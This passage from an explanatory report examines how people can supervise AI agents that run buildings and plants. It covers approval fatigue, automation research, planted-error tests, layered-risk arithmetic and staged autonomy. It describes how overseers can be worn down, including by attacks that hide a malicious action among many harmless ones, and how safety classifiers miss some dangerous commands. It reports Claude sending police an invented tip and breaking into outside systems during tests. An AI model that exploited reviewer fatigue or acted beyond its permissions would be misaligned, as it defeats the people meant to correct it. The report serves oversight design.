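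The last condition is the hardest to meet in a process plant, where the fault is often in the equipment. In the simulated acetone plant, the conventional controls alone could not prevent most of the stops, so they could not have served as a trusted controller that keeps the plant running. Simplex can still be useful there, but the trusted controller would shut the plant down safely instead.

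## Keeping the supervising person able to step in

Timers and backup controllers can keep the office from freezing, but somebody still has to find the seized burner or closed valve and notice when the agent is confidently wrong. An engineer can spend all day at an approval screen without doing either.

If the office agent needed approval for every change, it would send 432 requests a day, assuming three changes in each of its 144 daily cycles. At 30 seconds per request, reviewing them would take the supervisor 3.6 hours a day. A request would arrive every 3 minutes and 20 seconds on average, day and night, and most would be for a half-degree change in one room.

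### What a 93% approval rate shows

For a long time, the coding agent Claude Code asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which also describes *approval fatigue*, where people who approve requests often enough stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later figure of 97%.

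A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose 4 of the office's 432 daily requests are bad. An engineer who refuses only those four has an approval rate of 99.1%, and one who approves everything without reading it has a rate of 100%. An engineer who refuses 30 harmless requests and approves all four bad ones has a rate of 93%. Somebody has to know which requests were bad to tell these engineers apart.

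Anthropic also reports an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An engineer in the office who started at eight would pass the fiftieth request before eleven.

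The testers had no project of their own to lose, which probably made them careless. The company was also using the result to justify a change to its product. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline, since the stakes were just as low at the start of a session.

### Bainbridge's argument

The problem predates language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator. In practice, the operator has to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

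Operators need practice to take over control. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot and the process swings around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching may control the process like a beginner. Operators usually have to take over when something is wrong with the plant, which requires more skill than normal operation. Their knowledge for diagnosing faults also fades, because people recall best what they use often.

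To take over, a person also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The simulated acetone plant stops 6.9 minutes after its reflux pump fails, so an operator who had not been following it would still be reading the screens when it stopped.

Watching the system is no easier. In laboratory studies of vigilance, even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

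Good automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose the office's circulation pump is slowly wearing out. The agent raises the boiler water from 62 °C to 66 °C and later to 71 °C, which keeps the rooms at 20 °C. The engineer sees nothing wrong until the water reaches its 75 °C limit and the rooms turn cold. The gateway should therefore report unusual corrections as well as unusual room temperatures.

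Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

### Experiments on taking over

Later experiments measured the effect. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call it the lumberjack effect, after the saying that higher trees fall harder. They base it on their earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the degrees within each experiment and correlated the ranks with the results. A correlation of +1 means that a measure always rose with more automation, 0 that there was no relationship, and −1 that it always fell.

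| Measure | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and the person takes over | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by the participants | −0.24 |

*Situation awareness* means knowing what the system is doing and where it is heading. The loss at takeover was steepest (−0.90) when experiments moved from automation that analyses information to automation that selects the action. That figure seems to rest on only two experiments, so its direction is more reliable than its size. An agent that proposes setpoints counts as automation that selects the action, even if a person approves each setpoint.

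Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) instead studied licensed operating crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews followed realistic procedures with different degrees of automation. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

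Wickens and colleagues object that a valve in the plant failed, not the software under study, which helped the crews through test procedures. They also note that each condition had only eight crews. The awareness test asked which readings mattered, when it should have asked for the current values. The crews' own ratings of how far they were out of the loop did follow the predicted trend.

The first objection is convincing, and it matters for the office. With a good agent, the engineer may handle a broken pump better than before but do worse when the agent itself fails. Nobody has established how strongly the laboratory effect applies to professionals.

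### People supervising language-model agents

Newer studies have people supervise language-model agents, though mostly in office and programming work. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so someone who saw only the request would have no reason to refuse it.

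Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact command as well | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| The user's original rule and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

Reviewers clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information. The benefit of arranging it better is less certain: the adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. When the violation depended on several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests on each screen. Reviewing 432 requests a day on the best screen would take four hours, and about a quarter of the unsafe ones would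 still be approved. The office would probably approve a larger share, because a person who sees one unsafe request in a hundred has less reason for suspicion than one who sees six in twelve.

A better display can also make people surer of their mistakes. The new display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* raised users' confidence most when they were wrong, possibly because it put prominent green ticks beside requirements, including some that the software had confirmed incorrectly.

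People respond much better to visible failures than to silent ones. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* readily found defects that made a check fail but often missed those that didn't. One of 12 people interviewed beforehand described checking an agent's work at first and stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job. Bainbridge had already recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. For the office, this favours a gateway that sounds an alarm when readings conflict over one that quietly substitutes a plausible value.

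People who watch an agent live can still miss what it does. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people oversaw agents that operated websites, with the agent's written plan on one side of the screen and its actions on the other. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions as a result. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight strategies for similar agents, in which the choice of strategy changed how many problematic actions reached users more than it changed users' ability to correct them. If that holds for buildings, the office gains more by keeping bad proposals away from the engineer than by asking the engineer to read them more closely.

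### Does supervision wear people down?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agent design damages the abilities that oversight requires. Users have to pursue a goal and monitor the agent at the same time, while the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can follow. Under that load, people fall back on rules of thumb. Dhanorkar and colleagues, for example, found developers treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Users also get less practice at the underlying work.

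Users' fatigue could also create a feedback loop. Developers may train or evaluate agents on users' approvals. Tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so agents trained on those approvals would produce more of them, leaving later users with even less to examine.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines does not show that they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent's user has to authorise steps in a plan that is already running. They accept that better explanations would help, but reading an explanation takes attention that the agent has already used up.

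The opposing view is that constant approval never protected people much, and that automatic checks with a few well-chosen interruptions protect them better. Anthropic tested its automatic classifier on the same 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw, and it blocked 937 (89.0%). The testers caught only six of the commands it allowed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 89.6%. In real sessions that a safety system had flagged, serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so other differences may explain part of that gap.

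The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant confirmation fails, but points to the 11% of commands that the classifier let through. An earlier test used 52 harder cases, all real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic itself warns that the classifier does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. The classifier also lacks information about changes made by hand, such as a valve that a plumber closed that morning.

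As users gain experience, they seem to choose to work with fewer approvals. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports usage data in which new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent in 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Resilient Cyber interprets this as a deliberate change of strategy, while The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise in interventions as small. These figures don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

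The evidence suggests that people catch more errors when they are asked for fewer approvals. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Mitchell and colleagues also recommend grouped requests, automatic checks and limits on what an agent may do alone. Their claim about skill loss has less direct support, because it relies on studies of other tasks, such as essay writing, and on people's own accounts of using agents.

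It still deserves weight, because an engineer who hears from the agent twice a month has little contact with the boiler. But approving 432 requests a day wouldn't teach the engineer to run it either. The office would do best to drop the routine approvals, which would save 25 hours a week, and spend part of that time on practice.

### Fewer requests, and the right ones

Cutting requests helps only if the remaining ones include enough of the bad proposals. A simulation by Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, makes it possible to estimate how many. In the simulation, a reviewer's chance $r$ of catching a dangerous action depends on the number of requests already reviewed, $\ell$:

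$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr).$$

With a capacity $C$ of 25, the reviewer catches every bad request among the first 25. The chance of catching a bad one then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it levels off at 20%. In the office, an engineer who reviews all 432 requests therefore catches about 28% of the bad ones, while one who reviews only 25 catches every bad request among them. The shorter list is safer if it contains more than 28% of the day's bad requests. A random selection would contain 6%, so the gateway has to be reasonably good at picking out bad requests.

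Turan assumed this fatigue curve and did not measure it in people. It overstates how well a fresh reviewer performs, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on.

The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, a malicious action hidden behind 50 harmless ones got through 40% of the time. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire reviewers. The gateway already suspends the agent after too many calls in one night, and a sudden surge of requests should suspend it too.

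Grouping changes is the easiest way to cut the number of requests. One request for each cycle would bring the office's 432 down to 144, and a daily plan would need only one. People also seem to examine plans more critically. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests, though some of those rejections were surely about taste rather than danger. A bad change can go unnoticed in a group of 40 sensible ones, so the screen should put unusual changes first and let the engineer refuse them separately.

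Software can also learn which requests a person would approve. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an agent could share in various situations. Their model combined each person's past answers with those of similar people and predicted decisions with 85.1% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 66.9% without the person's past answers, and was 94.4% on the cases where the model's confidence was high.

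Even at 94.4%, the office would get about 24 wrong decisions in 432. That may be tolerable when the decision is whether to allow 22 °C in the meeting room, as the engineer always does, but not when it affects the boiler. The method also copies bad habits. If an engineer approves everything at midnight, the software learns to do the same. Learned preferences should therefore expire, and they should only decide which permitted changes the agent must ask about, never expand what it may do.

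### Seeing and running the plant without the agent

An engineer who knows the building only through the agent's summaries can't tell when a summary is wrong. Bainbridge passes on a suggestion to wire the displays for the main process readings directly to the instruments and leave the finer detail to software. For the office, a gauge on the boiler, a gas meter and a plain thermometer on the north side would be enough. They might cost a few hundred dollars and take five minutes a day to read, but they only help if the engineer reads them.

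More elaborate displays of what the automation is doing have had mixed results. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports benefits in two experiments where the automation controlled single components. A third experiment did not reproduce them when the automation took over the steps of a procedure, which is closer to what an agent does.

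Operators maintain their skills by regularly running the system by hand. Bainbridge suggests hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impossible. Operators can learn how a process generally behaves on a simple simulator, but they need a realistic one to develop fast, accurate reactions. In the office, the engineer could run the heating by hand for one morning a month, while the agent only gives advice. This would take about three hours, use some extra gas and perhaps lead to a few complaints. The engineer should choose mornings in different weather, because running the heating on a mild day is little preparation for frost.

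Drills let the engineer practise handling events that are unlikely to occur on a quiet morning. Once a season, the building manager could announce that the agent and the network are down and time how long the engineer takes to reach the boiler, find the fault and restore the heating. This takes an evening's work and poses a small risk to the equipment, so a second person should stand by. Because people can't rehearse faults that nobody has imagined, Bainbridge recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies. An operator who has only learned to follow instructions will struggle when the instructions don't fit.

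### Testing attention with planted errors

A *planted error* is a bad proposal that the gateway sends to the engineer on purpose, to measure what share of bad proposals the engineer catches. That share can't be worked out from the approval rate. The gateway marks each planted error internally, so pressing "allow" on one changes nothing in the building.

The planted errors have to pass the automatic checks. A request for 95 °C is a poor test because the gateway would normally reject it before the engineer saw it. A much better test is a request to heat the north side on a day when the engineer knows the ducts are open.

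Suppose the engineer catches 24 of 30 planted errors. The catch rate is 80%, but 30 trials leave a lot of room for luck. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives the range of true rates that fit the result:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.8$, $n = 30$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the interval for the engineer's catch rate runs from about 63% to 90%. The earlier boiler calculation assumed that the engineer catches 80% of errors, so asking a question was worthwhile when the probability of an error was above 0.9%. At a catch rate of 63%, that threshold rises to 1.1%, so the decision barely changes. But this result can't support a design that depends on the engineer catching at least three-quarters of errors, because the interval extends below 75%.

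Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many trials. If the engineer catches 96 of 120 planted errors, the interval runs from 72% to 86%. At one planted error a week, 30 trials take seven months and 120 take more than two years. Planting errors more often would shorten this, but Bainbridge warns against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators then stop trusting it. The building manager should tell the engineer that planted errors exist, and the gateway should reveal each one as soon as the engineer has answered.

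The engineer's average catch rate can be high even if the rate is low during the hours that matter most. If the engineer caught all 20 errors planted during the day but only 4 of the 10 planted at night, the total would still be 24 of 30, or 80%. The night rate would be 40%, with an interval from 17% to 69%, so the office should not depend on approvals at night.

The test also has to count good proposals that the engineer refuses, since someone who refuses everything catches every planted error. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors should lead to a break, a change of duties or retraining. They also warn that such records amount to workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge performance. An engineer who fears a bad appraisal has good reason to refuse anything doubtful, including good proposals that would keep rooms warm.

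## Working out what is lost when the person is removed

Judging proposals is only part of what the engineer does for the building. The building manager could reasonably question whether the office needs an engineer who, when woken at night, catches only four in ten bad proposals. But before removing anyone, the manager has to list the engineer's other duties and find out what else could do them.

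### What software and devices can partly replace

The engineer knows some things that no sensor records, such as the contractors' plan to open the north-side ducts. More sensors would narrow this gap, but only for things somebody thought to measure. A person walking through a boiler room can notice a smell of gas, a rattling bearing or a puddle without looking for any of them.

A person on site can smell a fuel leak, which is useful but a poor substitute for a working level gauge. At the Buncefield fuel terminal in England in December 2005, both level instruments on a petrol tank failed and the tank overflowed. A driver smelled the petrol and pressed the fire alarm, but the vapour still exploded. Specialists from industry and the safety regulator later wrote in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) that the smell can alert somebody who knows what it means but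 is unlikely to show where the leak is.

A person also makes different mistakes from a language model. Using a second model to check the agent's proposals can replace some of that independence, though possibly less than the second model's test results suggest. Suppose it misses one in ten bad proposals on a general test, but half of those the agent actually makes, because both models misread the same situations. It would then catch only half of the agent's bad proposals, when the designer expected it to catch nine-tenths.

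Watchdog timers, the gateway and the boiler cut-out can all stop the agent, usually faster than a person could, but only under conditions that somebody has built into them. A person can stop it for any reason, such as a technician having an arm inside the air handler. This requires a physical switch and somebody nearby, not necessarily the engineer, who knows about it.

Repair is harder to replace. A gas meter can show that the burner has failed and the agent can order a contractor, but a person still has to come and fix it. On the Friday night at −10 °C, the heating had to restart within about 15 hours. An office without its own engineer needs a contractor who will promise to finish a repair in that time, even at a weekend. The office would still depend on a person, who would know the building less well than its own engineer.

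### What still needs a person

An agent can meet its target even when the target is wrong. Suppose the office agent has to cut gas use while keeping every room thermometer at 19 °C or above. By late January, gas use is down 15% and every thermometer reads 20 °C. The engineer goes upstairs and finds fan heaters under half the desks. People were cold in the draught from the windows, their heaters are warming the thermometers, and the electricity bill has risen by more than the gas bill has fallen. An electricity meter would have shown the increase, but only a person could decide to count electricity as well as gas.

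The occupants also have to agree to the arrangement, and the agent can't agree for them. It can collect temperature requests and apply the median, but it can't settle whether using the median is fair or whether the company may record when each room is occupied. If 30 of 40 people accept the occupancy sensors, the other ten need somebody who can hear their objections and change the system. The building manager could do this in a few hours a year without monitoring the agent.

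Responsibility doesn't require constant watching either, but it has to rest with people, as the security agencies insist for functional safety. If nobody supervises the agent, whoever set its limits and decided that supervision was unnecessary becomes responsible for a burst pipe. That person needs the power to change the limits and enough information to know when to do so, or they will be blamed for failures they couldn't prevent.

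### What the building gains

Speed matters most in process plants. The plant stops 6.9 minutes after the reflux pump fails, and the faster of the two configurations compared earlier could send its command in about two and a half minutes if it didn't wait for approval. Saving a few minutes hardly matters for the office boiler, which can wait for hours. Removing the approval step helps the office more at night, when an agent that needs approval can't act until the engineer wakes up.

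Removing the engineer improves consistency less than one might expect, because the gateway applies the same limits either way and the language model's answers still vary.

Removing the person also removes mistaken human overrides. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers refused between 8% and 14% of safe requests, depending on the screen. At those rates, an engineer who reviewed 48 good proposals a day would refuse four to seven. People also forget to undo their own changes. If the engineer turns the boiler up by hand for a Friday meeting and doesn't release the setting, the gateway locks the agent out all weekend.

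Removing people from a dangerous plant also keeps them away from its hazards. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* warns that sending operators to investigate a leak can put more people near the vapour when it ignites.

### Putting a number on the protection

The protective part of the engineer's job is the easiest to estimate. *Layers-of-protection analysis* (LOPA) estimates how often a hazard gets past every safeguard. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, traces it to the 1990s, when an American chemical-safety centre and several companies, including Dow, developed it. The analyst starts with how often something goes wrong and multiplies by the chance that each layer fails when needed:

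$$f_{\text{harm}} = f_{\text{start}} \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Suppose the office agent makes ten harmful proposals a year. The validator misses 1 in 10, the engineer misses 1 in 10 of those that remain, and the protective system fails 1 time in 100. The result is

$$10 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$$

harmful events a year, or one in a thousand years.

The protective system covers only some kinds of harm. For a cold office, which frost protection does not prevent, the last factor is 1.

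| The engineer | Events a year, with a protective system | Events a year, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Catches nine in ten | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Catches half | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Is removed | 0.01 | 1 |

Removing a good engineer makes either kind of harm ten times as frequent. With a protective system, that adds 0.009 events a year. If each event is a $5,000 burst pipe, the added cost is $45 a year, only $10 more than the $35 assumed earlier for one question to the engineer. If each event destroys a $5 million laboratory, the added cost is $45,000 a year. Without a protective system, the increase is 0.9 events a year, so even if each event loses only a working day worth $2,000, the added cost is $1,800 a year.

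When an accident could kill people, layer of protection analysis (LOPA) compares its estimated frequency with a maximum tolerable frequency, because average cost is the wrong test. For an explosion that could hurt the public, Chambers sets that maximum at one event in ten million years.

The manager can also remove the engineer for only part of the day. Suppose a third of the harmful proposals come at night, and the engineer catches 90% of those made by day and 40% of those made at night. With a protective system, there would be 0.0027 events a year with review at all hours, 0.0040 with review only by day, and 0.01 with no review. Most of the protection comes from the daytime reviews, so the engineer could sleep through the night with a modest loss of safety.

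### How much credit an operator gets

Assuming that the engineer misses only 1 in 10 is generous by industry standards. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* caps the credit for an operator's response at a factor of ten if the alarm arrives through the plant's ordinary control system. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* describes some practitioners who give no credit and others who allow a factor of more than ten. According to *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011), some companies give no credit partly because human error at a site is difficult to measure.

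The office engineer caught 24 of 30 planted errors, which would justify a factor of five and give 0.002 events a year. Even that may be too much credit, because the cap was meant for alarms. An operator who hears a high-level alarm has one clear thing to do, whereas an engineer reading a proposal has to work out whether anything is wrong.

The British guidance also counts a person as a safeguard only if they have a way to detect the danger, decide on a response and act in time. A message to an engineer who is asleep fails the last condition, so it gets no credit. Occasional, unplanned checks for an overflow get none either. Someone who caused the problem may not count as the safeguard against it. For example, an operator who failed to stop filling a tank at the right level may get no credit for answering the later alarm. In the office, the engineer who set a wrong limit is likewise a poor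 choice to notice its effects.

### One faulty sensor behind several layers

Multiplying the layers' failure rates works only if the layers fail independently. Suppose one of the ten harmful proposals each year is caused by a thermometer that reads 20 °C when the room is at 12 °C. The agent proposes lowering the heating. The validator and the engineer's screen use the same thermometer, so the proposal passes both checks. The checks are still independent for the other nine proposals.

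| What the layers rely on | Events a year with the engineer | Events a year without |
|---|---|---|
| No shared sensor fault | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Validator and engineer share the faulty thermometer | 0.0109 | 0.019 |
| The engineer has a separate thermometer | 0.0019 | 0.019 |
| Validator, engineer and protective system all share the faulty one | 1.0009 | 1.009 |

In the second row, harm is almost eleven times as frequent as in the first, and the engineer prevents less than half of it. A plain wall thermometer restores most of the protection if the engineer reads it. In the last row, a single fault defeats every layer, and the engineer makes almost no difference.

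Chambers applies the same rule to a petrol tank. The operator's response to the high-level alarm normally has a failure probability of 0.1. If the level gauge sticks, the probability rises to 1, because the alarm relies on the same gauge. A second operator, who measures the level in another way at set intervals, still gets full credit.

### When people also cause the accidents

The tank example can be taken further, because people appear in it both as safeguards and as causes. Ships deliver petrol about 50 times a year, and each filling takes a day. An overflow leads to a Buncefield-type explosion only if the air is calm, which it is 3% of the time, and the vapour ignites late, with a probability of 0.8. The gauge sticks once in ten years on average, and this matters only during the 13.7% of the year when the tank is filling. With the second operator and an automatic trip that each fail 1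 time in 10, the frequency of explosions from a stuck gauge is

$$0.1 \times 0.137 \times 0.03 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \approx 3.3 \times 10^{-6} \text{ a year,}$$

or 3.3 in a million years. The middle column below converts the results of Chambers to the same unit. The last column repeats the calculation without the two human checks.

| Cause of the overflow | Explosions per million years | Without the two human checks |
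|---|---|---|
| Level gauge sticks or reads low | 3.3 | 33 |
| Somebody opens the valves to the wrong tank | 6 | 600 |
| Somebody miscalculates the free space | 6 | 600 |
| The ship delivers too much | 6 | 600 |
| Tank valve fails to close | 0.7 | 7 |
| Total | 22 | 1,840 |

Explosions are about 84 times as frequent without the checks. But human errors account for 18 of the original 22. For instance, someone chooses the wrong tank once in 200 fillings, or about once every four years.

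Suppose automation replaced everyone and never made any of the three errors. Only the two equipment faults would remain, and they would cause about 40 explosions per million years, 1.8 times the original total. The stuck gauge would be the main problem, because nobody would be measuring the level separately. An independent automatic measurement that reduced the risk tenfold would bring the total down to 4. Removing people can therefore make a plant safer, but only if something takes over their independent checks as well as their routine work.

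These probabilities are typical of the studies Chambers has reviewed, but neither Chambers nor the UK's Health and Safety Executive endorses them for use elsewhere. The original total of 22 is about 220 times the target frequency, so this plant would need another shutdown system even with its operators in place.

### A wheat season without a farmer

In September 2026, Kaushik and colleagues published the wheat study mentioned earlier, an attempt to manage a long physical task without human intervention. On each of 241 simulated days, ordinary code summarised the weather, soil and crop. One agent combined the summaries, a second chose whether to apply water, one of three fertilisers or nothing, and a third reviewed the amount. Code then checked that the action was permitted. A fourth agent assessed the results and advised the others. All four agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, and each run took 964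 model calls, one per agent per day.

The table compares the agents with the reinforcement-learning controller, first in the conditions the controller was trained on and then with a different location, soil and weather year.

| | Agents, first environment | Trained controller, first environment | Agents, second environment | Trained controller, second environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield (kg/ha) | 4,152 | 5,976 | 6,519 | 110 |
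| Nitrogen (kg/ha) | 68 | 554 | 98 | 632 |
| Phosphorus (kg/ha) | 12 | 142 | 16 | 170 |
| Potassium (kg/ha) | 72 | 258 | 100 | 360 |
| Irrigation (cm) | 21 | 141 | 28.5 | 113 |

Kaushik and colleagues call the first result competitive, but a farmer might not, because the agents harvested 31% less, although they used far less fertiliser and water. In the second environment, the agents clearly did better. The controller may have been a weak baseline, since its training took less than three hours on one laptop-class processor. The study also gives a single result per environment, with no spread across repeated runs.

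With nobody watching, the controller applied 632 kg of nitrogen per hectare and more than a metre of water to a field that produced almost nothing. A farmer would presumably have seen the state of the crop and stopped long before harvest. The agents received daily feedback, which partly made up for the lack of a person. For example, after one dose of potassium sharply raised the amount in the soil, they avoided another and applied a little nitrogen.

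But the reviewing agent could only approve, raise or lower the amount. It could not change the type of action or cancel it, so the system replaced a person's judgement about quantity but not their power to refuse. If the deciding agent chose to water a soaked field, the reviewer could at best cut the dose from 2 cm to 0.5 cm, which is still 50 cubic metres of water per hectare. In one published example, the feedback to the reviewer included advice to reject irrigation while the soil was moist enough, which the reviewer could not do. Allowing "no action" as an answer would fix this.

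The other baselines were a fixed schedule and no intervention at all. Nobody farmed the simulated field by hand or supervised the agents, so the study shows that the agents can complete a simulated season alone, but not what a farmer would have added. Vyas and Mercangöz likewise compared their agents with an acetone plant without an agent, and none of their five validators was a person.

Neither study ran the same agent with and without a human operator. These two studies are a small part of the literature, and someone may have made the comparison elsewhere. Running it would be practical because Vyas and Mercangöz have released their simulator and fault scenarios. A researcher could give trained operators the same 20 faults and let them approve, refuse or stop the agent's actions. Without such results, the factor of ten for the office engineer remains an assumption.

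### Errors that nobody finds

LOPA counts how often harm starts, but an error can also do more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed several cases in which Claude did things on real websites that it should not have. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

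The model sent the tip on 18 July. Police learned of it only when the company told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

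Searching the records afterwards can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during tests. The search missed some transcripts in which Claude had internet access. The company found them in August, and they included an incident from January.

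In a building, an error that triggers no alarm can run up costs in the same way. Suppose the office agent keeps empty rooms at 23 °C every night. The setting is within its allowed range, so no alarm sounds, but it wastes $30 of gas a night. An engineer who walks into an unusually warm corridor at eight the next morning can stop it after $30. A weekly review of the gas meter would find it after $210 at most. Without either check, the first person to notice might be whoever pays the gas bill. If that took 81 nights, as in Philadelphia, the waste would reach $2,430.

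## Testing the arrangement and widening autonomy in stages

The building manager can decide gradually whether the office can do without the engineer's approval. The agent can start with no control and gain it in steps, while the manager measures which mistakes the engineer still catches. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which ASD's ACSC issued jointly with other national cybersecurity agencies in May, recommends that owners widen an agent's access in phases and use continuous evaluation to decide when to extend it and when to cut it back.

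Each action moves through the stages separately, so the agent may adjust the thermostats on its own while it still needs approval to control the boiler. The authority table sets the furthest stage each action can reach, which is advice for the door locks and the gas valve.

### Six stages

The manager first has to define a serious error, or people will excuse each one as it happens. In the office, a serious error could be any command or missed call that would put the pipes at risk, overheat the water or leave a room below 18 °C during working hours. Choosing 21 °C when the engineer would have chosen 20.5 °C wouldn't count.

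In a *replay*, the agent receives last winter's readings one cycle at a time, without seeing later readings, and proposes an action for each cycle. He and Jazizadeh's home agent averaged 23 seconds a reply. At that speed, replaying 90 days of ten-minute cycles takes about three and a half days. However, the log only records how the building responded to the settings that people chose. If the boiler stayed at 60 °C one morning, only a digital twin can estimate what would have happened at 68 °C.

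In *silent running*, the agent reads live data from the building and logs its proposals, but it can't change anything. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to agents for smaller companies, calls this the most important discipline. Silent running exposes missing data, fragile connections, unnecessary requests for help and corrections that staff make without recording them, such as an engineer opening a sticking valve by hand every cold Monday. To judge the proposals fairly, the engineer should compare them with the changes people made, without knowing which is which. Silent running can't show whether the agent would make a boiler setting swing back and forth, because the agent never responds to the effects of its own commands.

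At the advice stage, the engineer reads the agent's proposals and carries out the good ones by hand. At the approval stage, the gateway carries out each proposal the engineer approves. Approving all 432 daily changes would exhaust the engineer, so the trial could cover only the boiler and four rooms during working hours, at about 20 requests a day. Everything else would stay on the timetable. At the veto stage, changes go ahead unless the engineer blocks them within a set time. Finally, the agent acts on its own within the limits, at first only by day and later at night too.

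The numbers below are illustrative.

| Stage | What the office records | Moves on when | Goes back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on past data | Proposals, the readings behind them, the engineer's actual changes, the twin's forecast | 300 sampled moments contain no serious error | A serious error occurs: fix the agent and draw new moments |
| Silent running | Live proposals, the gateway's verdicts, late or missing data | 300 sampled proposals over four weeks, with five frosty mornings, contain no serious error | A serious error occurs: return to replay |
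| Advice only | The engineer's decision and reason, and the effect on the rooms | The engineer follows 60 pieces of advice without a serious error | Advice rests on a false reading that the agent could have checked: return to silent running |
| Approval of each action | Requests, answers, response times, readings afterwards, planted errors | 300 approved changes cause no serious error, and the engineer catches enough planted errors | A change has an effect that nobody predicted: return to advice |
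| Veto window | Announcements, delivery times, objections and reasons | 300 announced changes cause no serious error, and spot checks show that the engineer reads the messages | A harmful change goes through: return to approval |
| Autonomy within limits | Every command, its result, every call, weekly gas use | This is the last stage | A serious error, a missed call or a failed drill occurs: return to approval |

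With ten announcements a day in the veto window, the first five stages take about 17 weeks. An office that starts in October would finish around the end of January if nothing goes wrong.

A named person should sign off before an agent moves to a stage with more autonomy, but its return to an earlier stage should be automatic. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends triggers that restrict an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly. ISACA, an association for technology auditors, calls for a kill switch at every stage and a tested way to return to manual control.

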